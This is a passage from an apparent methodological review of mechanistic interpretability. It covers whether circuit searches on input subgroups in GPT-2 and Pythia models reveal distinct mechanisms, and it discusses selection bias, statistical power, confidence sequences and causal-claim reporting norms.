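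Averaging within a class can cancel out incidental features and still preserve the difference between classes, but only if the classes match a real division in how the model works. For IOI, sorting the prompts by name order would fit what Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, the same sorting would put several groups of circuits into each class, so the class averages would merge them again.

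## When splitting inputs into subgroups fails to isolate a circuit

Separate searches can return different circuits for two input classes even if the model handles both the same way, and a researcher may mistake these circuits for specialised mechanisms. The results can differ because several circuits perform the same function and each search returns only one, or because of how the researcher formed the classes.

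### Circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests for this error with a task that requires the same computation on every input. In literal sequence copying, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, then has to produce the target. The researchers grouped words by their frequency in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models, into four bands of 703 lower-case words each. They filled each prompt with words from a single band and matched word lengths across bands, because rare words tend to be longer. In a control condition, they sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency.

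They searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes an edge if corrupting it changes the output by less than a threshold. They set each model's threshold on the control condition, so no threshold was tuned to a band. They ran the search on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using five conditions and three independently sampled sets of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

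The circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. In Pythia-160M, the average overlap was 0.589 within bands and 0.557 between them. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. They also transferred better. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two higher bands, while circuits from the higher bands reached 71.7% on the lower ones.

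The difference in circuit size could explain this asymmetry, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. A second task supports this explanation, because its circuits for rare words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

### Whether the differences affect what the circuits do

To find out whether the extra edges served one band in particular, the researchers began with the universal core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They describe adding the edges found in only one condition and measuring the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the other four. The transfer efficiency is

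average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the edges' own condition.

A value of 1 means that the edges help every condition equally, and a value near 0 means that they help only their own.

| Model | Gain on own condition | Average gain on other conditions | Transfer efficiency | Gain from random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% | 0.014 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% | 0.028 |
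| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% | 0.027 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% | 0.010 |

The study calls this pattern phantom specialisation: the circuits differ in structure, but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

The gains in the first column equal the gap in accuracy between the universal core and the full circuit. Yet the study reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. These results are consistent if the added edges were all of a circuit's edges outside the universal core. In that case, the table shows that whole circuits transfer well but gives little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

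The results for the universal core, the set of edges that appear in every circuit, don't depend on this ambiguity. The core alone retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding every edge found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is therefore too strict. If the model has several interchangeable routes, each search may keep a different one, so that none of them is in the universal core.

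Repeated searches on the same band find different edges even though the input class doesn't change. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three searches, yet the circuits kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy when tested on one another's prompts. Overlap between classes is therefore informative only when compared with overlap between repeated searches within a class. The comparison should also stay within one model, because the share of universal edges had a correlation of 0.96 with circuit size across the five pooled models but an average correlation of 0.01 within a model.

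EAP-IG, a different search method, gave a similar result. It selected mostly different edges from ACDC, and its circuits did at most 4.6 percentage points better on their own band than on others.

### Exchanging activations between bands

The researchers also ran interchange interventions. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a run on one prompt into a run on another, then checked whether the model produced the first prompt's target word. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for exchanges between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

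This test could succeed even if the model found the answer by a different route in each band. The researchers report the layer where the exchange worked best, which was late in every model, for example layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By that point, the stream at the final position may already contain the answer, so the exchange may only be copying it. The result shows that the bands represent the answer in a compatible format. Comparing the routes would require exchanging an earlier signal, such as the one that determines where the copying heads attend.

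The study did find one difference in processing, which was how early the models settled on their final prediction. Judging by the provisional prediction read off after each layer, this happened after 61% to 72% of the layers for common words and 78% to 90% for rare ones, depending on the model. The timing was almost the same in the extracted circuits as in the full models. Input classes can therefore differ in how early the answer emerges even if their circuits are interchangeable.

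### Keeping components or keeping connections

Transfer results depend on which edges the researcher keeps when testing a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge.

Suppose one class's circuit contains an edge from head A to head C, and the other's contains an edge from A to head D. Source-level evaluation keeps both edges in both circuits, so the two circuits behave identically and transfer perfectly between classes. This test would therefore not detect a difference in how the two classes use A, even if there were one.

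Source-level evaluation can also make an incomplete circuit look nearly faithful. The universal core's accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level but from 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in Pythia-1.4B.

### Whether the tests could have found specialisation

Failing to find specialisation means little unless the method can detect it. A positive control used small transformers trained either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and recall an answer memorised in training, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads impaired only copying and removing MLPs impaired only recall, which confirmed that the two rules used separate routes before the circuit search began.

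The search then found the separation in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211 and a transfer efficiency of −0.06.

The control shows that the method can detect a clean division between attention heads and MLPs. It is weaker evidence that the method would detect two mechanisms that share most of their heads in a large pretrained model.

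The study has other limits. The transfer test has an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if the advantage is at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The study also treats each edge as one unit across all token positions and doesn't separate the features inside a component. The transfer figures measure accuracy, so they would miss a loss in the logits too small to change the answer.

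The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between "is" and "are" when a nearer noun differs in number from the subject. Another 75 circuits had transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% across the three bands matched for word length. The edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically reliable own-band advantage, of 1.9 percentage points.

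This is a weaker example of phantom specialisation because the circuits from different bands differed less in structure. They overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches within a band, and in Pythia-410M they overlapped more. The interchange and source-level tests were not repeated on this task.

### Different circuits from the same prompts

Edge lists can differ far more than this even when the inputs are the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits on the same IOI task in GPT-2. They trained an on/off setting for every edge, rewarding small sets of edges that performed the task alone and whose removal left the model unable to perform it. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

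Two of the resulting circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared 96, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit chose the correct name on every test prompt with all other edges set to zero. If one search had used ABBA prompts and the other BABA prompts, the edge lists would have looked like strong evidence of two mechanisms.

As Chen and colleagues collected 20 such circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and the search still found another good circuit when they excluded any one of the three. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid mechanisms for the task, and that this redundancy is part of the model's normal operation. This differs from backup heads, which compensate only after an ablation.

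The evidence for multiple circuits is stronger than the evidence that the model normally uses all of them. Setting more than 96% of the edges to zero is a drastic intervention, and the search selects edges that work under those conditions.

The first pair of circuits also may not each support the task independently. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or edges outside both circuits interfere with the second circuit.

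### Selecting prompts by the model's success

Researchers often study only prompts that the model answers correctly, as Franco and colleagues did when tracing IOI circuits. But whether an answer is correct depends on the model's output, so selecting prompts this way can make components correlated even when they don't influence each other.

Suppose components A and B are each on for half of the prompts, independently of each other, and the model answers correctly if at least one of them is on:

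| A | B | Answer | Share of all prompts | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Correct | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| On | Off | Correct | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Off | On | Correct | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Off | Off | Wrong | 1/4 | 0 |

Across all prompts, the state of A doesn't help predict the state of B. Among the prompts answered correctly, B is on in half of the cases where A is on and in every case where A is off. The correlation between them in this subgroup is −0.5, so B looks like a backup that takes over when A is off. This is selection bias, because keeping only the correct answers removes exactly the prompts on which both are off.

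If each component is on with probability p, their correlation among correct answers is −(1 − p). With p = 0.9, the model is right 99% of the time and the correlation is only −0.1. The distortion is therefore small when the model almost always solves the task and larger when it often fails.

The split also changes the measured effects. Switching A off turns a third of the correct answers into wrong ones but never affects a wrong answer, since A is already off in those cases. A researcher might conclude that A belongs to a circuit used only for correct answers, even though the model follows the same rule on every prompt.

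Measuring the correlation on all prompts exposes the error. Switching A off also exposes it, because a real backup would then become active, but B would not change.

### A word that separates successes from failures

Successes and failures can also differ in an incidental property of the prompt. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared 239 successful and 61 failed IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features more active on the failures. The strongest was labeled "cryptographic keys", and its average activation was about 56 times higher on failed prompts.

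The feature was responding to the word "keys". GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 prompts in which the person gave away "the keys", but only 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature from the residual stream did not improve accuracy on the "keys" prompts, which fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The high failure rate on these prompts persisted in five random samples of prompts, but the feature ranked first in only one. The evidence that the feature caused the failures was therefore poor, even though the word reliably predicted them.

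Splitting prompts by whether the model succeeds also gives different subgroups under different scoring rules. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model generated was the right name, and measured 79.7% accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared the logits of the two names and measured 99.3%. Under the stricter rule, a prompt can count as a failure because the model continues with a word that isn't a name, even if it favours the right name over the wrong one.

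### Circuits that leave out the model's errors

A circuit that scores well on average may describe only the model's successes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often circuits chose the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts that the model got right and wrong. These are their IOI results in GPT-2 small when they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations:

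| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 circuit, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two possible answers, so the 2022 circuit gives the correct name on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. This barely affects the overall average because the model made only 884 errors on 100,000 prompts.

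The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less well than correct answers. On a set of difficult science questions, a Gemma model answered 38.4% of the prompts used to find a circuit incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also repeated an IOI search with half of the total weight on errors. This raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered it on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

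Some of the gaps arose because splitting inputs by whether the model answers correctly also splits them by confidence. Models tend to make errors when two answers have similar logits, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change the choice. For a Llama circuit on the same science questions, agreement was 80.0% on all correct answers and 54.9% on errors, but 46.7% on correct answers with margins as small as those of the errors. The circuit was unreliable whenever the model was nearly undecided, whether or not its answer was correct. In the IOI task, however, the gap remained after matching for margin.

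The IOI errors could suggest a separate mechanism for failure. Zhang and colleagues restored 63 pairs of heads and token positions that the 2022 circuit leaves out. On new prompts with 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Agreement on errors reached at most 41.3% with random additions of the same kind, and 20.4% with a simple bias towards the subject's name.

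The restored heads mostly worked through parts of the known circuit. Transferring the changed signal from the S-inhibition heads to the original circuit's name movers reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The object word influenced this signal. When the researchers replaced the object information in the restored heads with information from the word "snack", the circuit answered 107 of the 137 prompts correctly. Holding the S-inhibition outputs fixed undid 68 of those corrections.

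These errors are therefore poor evidence of a separate failure circuit. In most of them, the same S-inhibition heads and name movers produce the wrong name because they receive information that the 2022 circuit omits. That information would be missing from any circuit built only from successes, while studying only failures could make these heads look like part of a new mechanism.

### Grouping prompts by their measured effects

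A researcher who doesn't know which property of the input matters could let the effects define the classes. Rai and colleagues do this with DCD-Cluster, a method that groups prompts before searching for circuits:

1. Estimate an attribution score for every edge on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's list of marked edges to 20 numbers.
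4. Group prompts with similar numbers by k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

When the method was applied to mixtures of two tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, it split a mixture of indirect object identification (IOI) and sequence-completion prompts into four IOI groups and three sequence-completion groups. The IOI groups partly matched that task's variants, which used two people, three people, or letters in place of names, but the sequence-completion groups did not match the variants of their task. Circuits from one task's groups worked well on that task and almost never on the other, whereas circuits from random groups worked on both.

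The results within a single task were weaker. The method did best on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. It placed all the IOI prompts, and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts, in groups dominated by one variant. For four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits also clearly worked on different variants. But random splits produced an apparent boundary for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the groups did not consistently show more structure than random ones.

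Grouping by effects can also be circular. A clustering algorithm returns groups even if the effects vary continuously, and the groups will differ in the effects that defined them. For example, the denoising effect of name mover 10.0 has a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of about 1.05. If the effects were normally distributed, splitting the prompts at the mean would give two halves with average effects of about 1.66 and −0.02. The head would look essential in one half and irrelevant in the other, even if the spread came entirely from the choice of names and corrupted prompts.

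The researcher can test this by forming the groups with one set of corrupted prompts, then measuring the effects again on the same clean prompts with another set. If the spread came from the corrupted prompts, both halves would average about 0.82 the second time. If it came from the clean prompts, the halves would still differ, and new prompts with the same suspected property should show the difference too.

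Rai and colleagues guard against circularity by testing the circuits on new prompts and comparing the groups with variant labels that the clustering never used. But within single tasks, they set the number of groups to the number of variants because the automatic method produced too many groups. A researcher with an unlabelled dataset would not know how many variants there are. Rai and colleagues call the groups hypotheses about mechanisms, and clustering alone cannot support a stronger claim.

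### Classes with different corrupted prompts

Comparing input classes can mislead, even when the classes are defined before the model runs, if each class has its own kind of corrupted prompt. The interventions then differ as well as the inputs.

Suppose a component adds its activation directly to the output. The activation is 2 on clean prompts of both classes, 0 on corrupted prompts of class 1 and 1 on corrupted prompts of class 2. Noising the component lowers the output by 2 in class 1 and by 1 in class 2, although it does the same thing on every clean prompt. Exchanging the corrupted activations reveals the cause:

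| Clean prompt | Noising effect with class 1's corrupted activation | Noising effect with class 2's corrupted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Class 2 | 2 | 1 |

The effect depends only on the corrupted activation. If the component were more active on clean prompts of class 1, the rows would differ as well.

This problem arises in the frequency study. To corrupt a prompt, the researchers replaced the repeated words with random words from the same band, so a circuit for rare words faced rare corrupted words and a circuit for common words faced common ones. This could produce an own-band advantage by fitting each circuit to its band's corruption. The researchers therefore repeated the transfer test with two other replacements, zeros and average activations from corrupted prompts. The table gives the own-condition gain minus the average gain on the other conditions, in percentage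 points:

| Model | Same-band corruption | Zeros | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model with same-band corruption and in none with averages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes it to the corruption method, mainly because it disappeared with zeros. But in the three largest models, zeros left so little accuracy that the added edges gained less than half a percentage point on any band, so there was hardly any room for an advantage to appear. With averages, the advantage in these models was larger than with same-band corruption, though too variable to be significant. Only Pythia-160M clearly supports the explanation, so a small amount of real specialisation remains possible.

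The corrupted prompts may also have affected the results on model errors. Zhang and colleagues used prompts that could change the objects and places as well as the names. Activations from these prompts remove information about the original object, which influenced many of the recovered errors. If the corrupted prompts had changed only the names, the heads outside the circuit would have kept some of this information, and the 2022 circuit might have reproduced more of the errors.

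### Evidence for one mechanism or several

The frequency study and the transfer failures reported by Rai and colleagues are compatible. Word frequency changes the content of a copying prompt but leaves the required steps alone, whereas a third person in an IOI prompt changes what the model has to work out. The tests they used, taken together, give different patterns for the two explanations:

| Test | One mechanism with several possible circuits | Different mechanisms |
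|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Each circuit works on the other class about as well as a circuit found there | Both circuits fall well short on the other class |
| Shared core | The edges common to most circuits are enough for both classes | The common edges are not enough, and each class's own edges help only that class |
| Interchange of an intermediate signal | A signal from one class has the expected effect in the other | The signal has no effect or the wrong effect in the other class |

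Transfer should be the first criterion because it measures what the circuits do, but successful transfer does not prove that the classes share a mechanism. A large circuit may work on both classes because it contains two mechanisms, as the mixed-task circuits did. Testing progressively smaller circuits at the edge level makes this less likely. Failure to transfer in one direction may mean only that one circuit is smaller or of poor quality.

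Even if each subgroup's circuit fails on the other subgroup's inputs, repeated searches are needed as a baseline for how much circuits vary from one search to the next. Rai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each score by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't capture this variation. Their most convincing case is still the comparison between indirect object identification (IOI) prompts that use names and those that use letters. Testing the components that both circuits share and swapping intermediate activations between the two prompt types could show whether the whole mechanism differs or only its early steps.

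In GPT-2 small, prompts that differ in name order may share a mechanism at the name movers' step but not at the steps that prepare its input. The upstream signals that Franco and colleagues traced differ between ABBA and BABA prompts, but exchanging the S-inhibition heads' outputs between the two orders has the effect expected if the name movers read these outputs the same way in both.

Some differences between inputs may not divide them into distinct classes. In entity-binding prompts with eight objects, Rai and colleagues varied the position of the object that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall. The circuit for the first position scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Edge overlap between circuits fell gradually from between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and last, and circuits also transferred less well between more distant positions.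 Researchers could infer one mechanism from neighbouring positions or two from the first and last, but the results fit a gradual shift between components better than a boundary at any particular position.

None of these tests can distinguish multiple mechanisms if every class contains the same mix of them. If half of the prompts in every frequency band used one copying mechanism and half used another, each search would find the same mixture. The circuits would transfer between bands, their shared core would work in every band, and exchanges between bands would succeed as often as exchanges within them. So even when two classes appear to share a mechanism, the task may use more than one.

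## Estimating and reporting a claim about an input class

A researcher who compares ABBA and BABA prompts tests a limited number of each, but usually wants to make a claim about all prompts of each kind. To support that claim, the researcher needs to define the population, estimate the sampling error, and explain how they chose the component and the classes.

### The population behind an average

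*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) defines a component's importance as its average patching effect over a distribution of prompt pairs. This average depends on the corrupted prompts as well as the clean ones, so it is not a fixed property of the component.

For IOI, the distribution usually comes from a prompt generator with a few templates. Drawing more prompts gives a more precise average for that generator but no information about ABBA sentences with other wording.

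The circuit found for a task may depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. They also found that circuits depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than. But Franco and colleagues, using a different tracing method, found that wording made little difference for IOI in GPT-2 small. Neither result shows whether the circuits function differently. Determining that would require a transfer test.

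If effects vary between templates, the number of templates limits the precision of a general claim. Let τ be the standard deviation of the average effect between templates, and σ the standard deviation between prompts within a template. With T randomly chosen templates and n prompts spread evenly over them, the standard error of the overall average is

√(τ²/T + σ²/n).

With τ = 0.3, σ = 1 and 15 templates, 1,500 prompts give a standard error of 0.082. Using 150,000 prompts lowers it only to 0.078. A researcher who treated the 1,500 prompts as independent would report 0.027, about a third of the correct value.

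### Low power when comparing classes

A difference between classes is harder to estimate than the average effect over all prompts. If the effects on n prompts have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard error of σ/√n, ignoring variation between templates. Splitting the prompts into two equal classes leaves n/2 in each, so the difference between the class averages has a standard error of 2σ/√n. Detecting a difference half as large as the average effect therefore takes 16 times as many prompts as detecting the average effect.

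The denoising effect of name mover 10.0 has a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of about 1.05. With 50 prompts in each class, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 0.59, which is almost three quarters of the mean. With 500 prompts in each class, the detectable difference falls to 0.19.

When power is low, researchers can easily mistake a missed difference for no difference. They may also be tempted to test each class separately, which doesn't test whether the classes differ. Suppose a head's effect is 0.5 in one class and 0.2 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the first effect differs significantly from zero, but the difference between them is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.28, so the data don't show that the classes differ.

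Researchers can compare name orders more precisely because every ABBA prompt has a BABA version with the same words. They can calculate the difference in effect within each pair and average across pairs. If the effects on the two versions have a correlation of 0.8, pairing cuts the standard error by more than half.

### Uncertainty about a whole circuit

A circuit is a list, so it is harder to summarise with a standard error. Méloux and colleagues instead use a bootstrap, creating 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement and repeating the entire circuit search on each. They report that exact patching effects vary widely between inputs from the same distribution, that gradient approximations add error, and that the circuits are unstable under nearly every source of variation they tested.

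Selecting edges by a cutoff can turn small changes in scores into large changes in the circuit. For example, an edge whose score is right at the cutoff will appear in about half of the resampled circuits. The variation among resampled circuits within a class is the baseline for comparing the circuits of two classes. But resampling individual prompts leaves out variation between templates, so a claim about new wording requires resampling whole templates.

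Some of this instability comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher propose CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change. They ran both methods on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, and the circuits CEAP found on different samples generally overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found.

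### Testing many heads and many classes

Suppose every head in GPT-2 small has the same effect on ABBA and BABA prompts, and a researcher tests all 144 for a difference at the 5% level. About seven will appear to differ by chance. If the tests are independent, the largest of the 144 differences will typically be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which would look convincing if the researcher reported only that head. Trying ten ways of dividing the prompts into two classes raises the number of tests to 1,440 and the expected number of false positives to 72.

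The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 144 heads, a difference has to exceed about 3.6 standard errors instead of 2. This lowers the power further. In the example of head 10.0 with 500 prompts per class, the smallest detectable difference rises from 0.19 to 0.29.

Alternatively, the researcher can choose a head and a pair of classes using one set of prompts and test that single comparison on another. This also removes a bias in the estimate, because the largest difference measured in a search is probably due in part to chance. The new prompts need new templates if the claim is about more than the original wording.

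### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, presents a method (CIF) for putting valid confidence intervals around the results of interventions. The target is

θ = the average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from 𝒟 and I drawn from Π.

Here X is an input, such as a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, drawn from a distribution 𝒟. I is an intervention drawn from a distribution Π, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. In activation patching, Y is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean outputs that denoising recovers. CIF can also evaluate a simplified model of a network by how often the model and the network disagree under matching interventions.

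Stating Π matters because the choice of Π can change the answer. In an experiment with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Asiaee swapped some internal values between inputs and checked whether a compressed version of the network still agreed with the original. One compressed version agreed in 98.4% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

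An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If the researcher checks the result after every hundred prompts and stops when it looks good, each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. CIF uses confidence sequences, which have at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size simultaneously. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ over all possible sample sizes by setting

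δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²),

which adds up to δ. The interval after n tests is the observed average plus or minus √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)). After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size.

A second version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m of the true average, it tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. After each score B, the capital is multiplied by

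1 + λ(B − m),

where λ is a bet chosen from earlier results. If m is the true average, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, and the chance of the capital ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The method excludes every m for which it does reach 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

CIF also lets the researcher test suspected failures more often, as long as the average corrects for this. Suppose Π gives equal weight to an easy intervention with a score of 1 and a hard one with a score of 0.2, so the target is 0.6. If 80% of the tests use the hard intervention, the raw average is 0.36. To correct this, the researcher multiplies each score by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its sampling probability. The weights are then 0.625 for the hard intervention and 2.5 for the easy one, and the weighted average is 0.6. CIF always draws a fixed share of interventions from Π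 itself, which keeps the weights bounded.

This flexibility applies only to interventions. The guarantee requires inputs to be independent draws from 𝒟, so it does not hold if a researcher searches for ABBA prompts on which a head fails and adds them to the sample. In a comparison, sampling that adapted to past failures also took more tests than ordinary sampling. The median was 118 tests versus 88 to show that fidelity was below 0.70, and 3,800 versus 1,217 to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90.

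For IOI in GPT-2 small, restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the gap on average. The betting method certified at least 90% recovery for the 13-head circuit after 102 prompt pairs, while the simpler method needed 1,875. But the three name movers alone also passed this threshold, after 110 pairs. Because the score comes from denoising, a high certified value doesn't show that the circuit includes the earlier heads the model normally needs.

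To compare ABBA and BABA prompts, a researcher can apply the same method to the difference in score within each matched pair. But CIF limits recovery to between 0 and 1, so a head that harms performance on BABA prompts would score 0, the same as a head with no effect. Dividing by the total effect can also create a difference in score between classes. Asiaee acknowledges that CIF deals with estimation and does not establish whether the metric captures the mechanism of interest or whether the data identify it.

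### Levels of causal claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often make stronger causal claims than their methods support. They use three levels from Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which are illustrated here with IOI claims:

| Level | Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Recorded activations | A head's output predicts the order of the names |
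| Intervention | Patching over a set of prompts | Patching head 9.6 changes the average output on these prompts |
| Counterfactual | The same prompt under a different internal state, with everything else specified | On this prompt, the model would have chosen the other name if head 9.6 had been in a different state |

According to Joshi and colleagues, patching head 9.6 shows that the head affects the output under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the effect will hold on all similar prompts, or that the head is *the* IOI mechanism, since other routes may exist.

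Joshi and colleagues treat most patching results as interventional because a counterfactual claim also needs a causal model that states what stays fixed. This distinction is less restrictive for claims about a network's own activations, because a patched run gives the exact output for that prompt. Claims about a concept, such as "if the model had not noticed the repeated name", are harder to support because the researcher must first establish which activations correspond to noticing the name. The open questions that Joshi and colleagues list include when patching a transformer gives a counterfactual answer.

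Even evidence at the right level can fail to distinguish between several explanations, which are then called an equivalence class. If two circuits respond identically to every intervention performed, the researcher has identified a class of circuits and should not claim to have found a unique one.

A pilot study examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% used language that could imply a higher level of evidence than the method provided. This share depends heavily on how one reads common words. Excluding claims flagged only for conventional wording, such as "the circuit", lowered it to 47.0%. A language model made the main annotations with human oversight. When seven models repeated the classification from fixed instructions, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. The study's annotation guide also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim,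 while its checklist for authors treats it as an association.

### What a finding needs to hold on new inputs

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim formalised the problem of transportability, which is whether a causal effect found in one population applies to another. In the simplest case, a measured property w accounts for every relevant difference between the tested prompts and the new ones. The researcher can then predict the average effect on the new prompts by averaging the effects measured at each value of w, weighted by that value's share of the new prompts.

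Suppose noising a head lowers the logit difference by 2 on short prompts and by 0.5 on long ones. If 80% of the tested prompts are short, the average drop is 1.7. In a new set with 20% short prompts, the average drop should be 0.8.

This calculation requires that the effect at each value of w be the same in both sets and that the tested prompts include every value of w found in the new set. New templates can easily violate either condition. The researcher can check by predicting the effect on a few new templates before measuring it. If the prediction fails, the claim should stay limited to the tested templates until the researcher finds out what else differs.

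### A proposal to disclose identification assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a reporting rule modelled on econometrics. A paper would have to:

1. State in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim in the abstract.
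3. List its identification assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. Give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against each core assumption.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They object to what they call validation metric substitution, where a paper supports a causal claim with a score such as faithfulness without stating the assumptions that connect the two. For activation patching, the assumptions they propose include that the circuit contains all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate dormant ones, and that the output measure reflects the property of interest.

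For their first audit, they deliberately selected ten papers, which a single coder assessed. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. Seven contained neither a test that could falsify an assumption nor a sensitivity analysis. Five fully substituted a validation score for assumptions, and three did so partly.

The second audit covered 30 papers and had two coders. Cohen's κ measures their agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

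| What the coders judged | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Falsifiability test | 77% | 0.52 |
| Validation score in place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Neither coder found a dedicated section in any of the 30 papers, but they saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would rarely reveal such a section in the main text. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a validation score, depending on how they resolved disagreements. When another coder judged the same records, agreement with the stricter version was even lower, with κ at 0.08 for disclosure and 0.25 for substitution.

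Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their proposal, because it shows that papers do not state assumptions clearly enough for them to be recognised. But an unclear coding scheme would also produce low agreement, so the audits are poor evidence of how often papers leave their assumptions unstated or untested. They are reasonable evidence that separate sections on assumptions are rare.

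### The case against a disclosure norm

Lin and Liu consider the objections that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, that formal disclosure is premature, and that the required sections could become boilerplate. They reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, does not impose a particular causal framework, and would come with guidance to help reviewers recognise empty statements.

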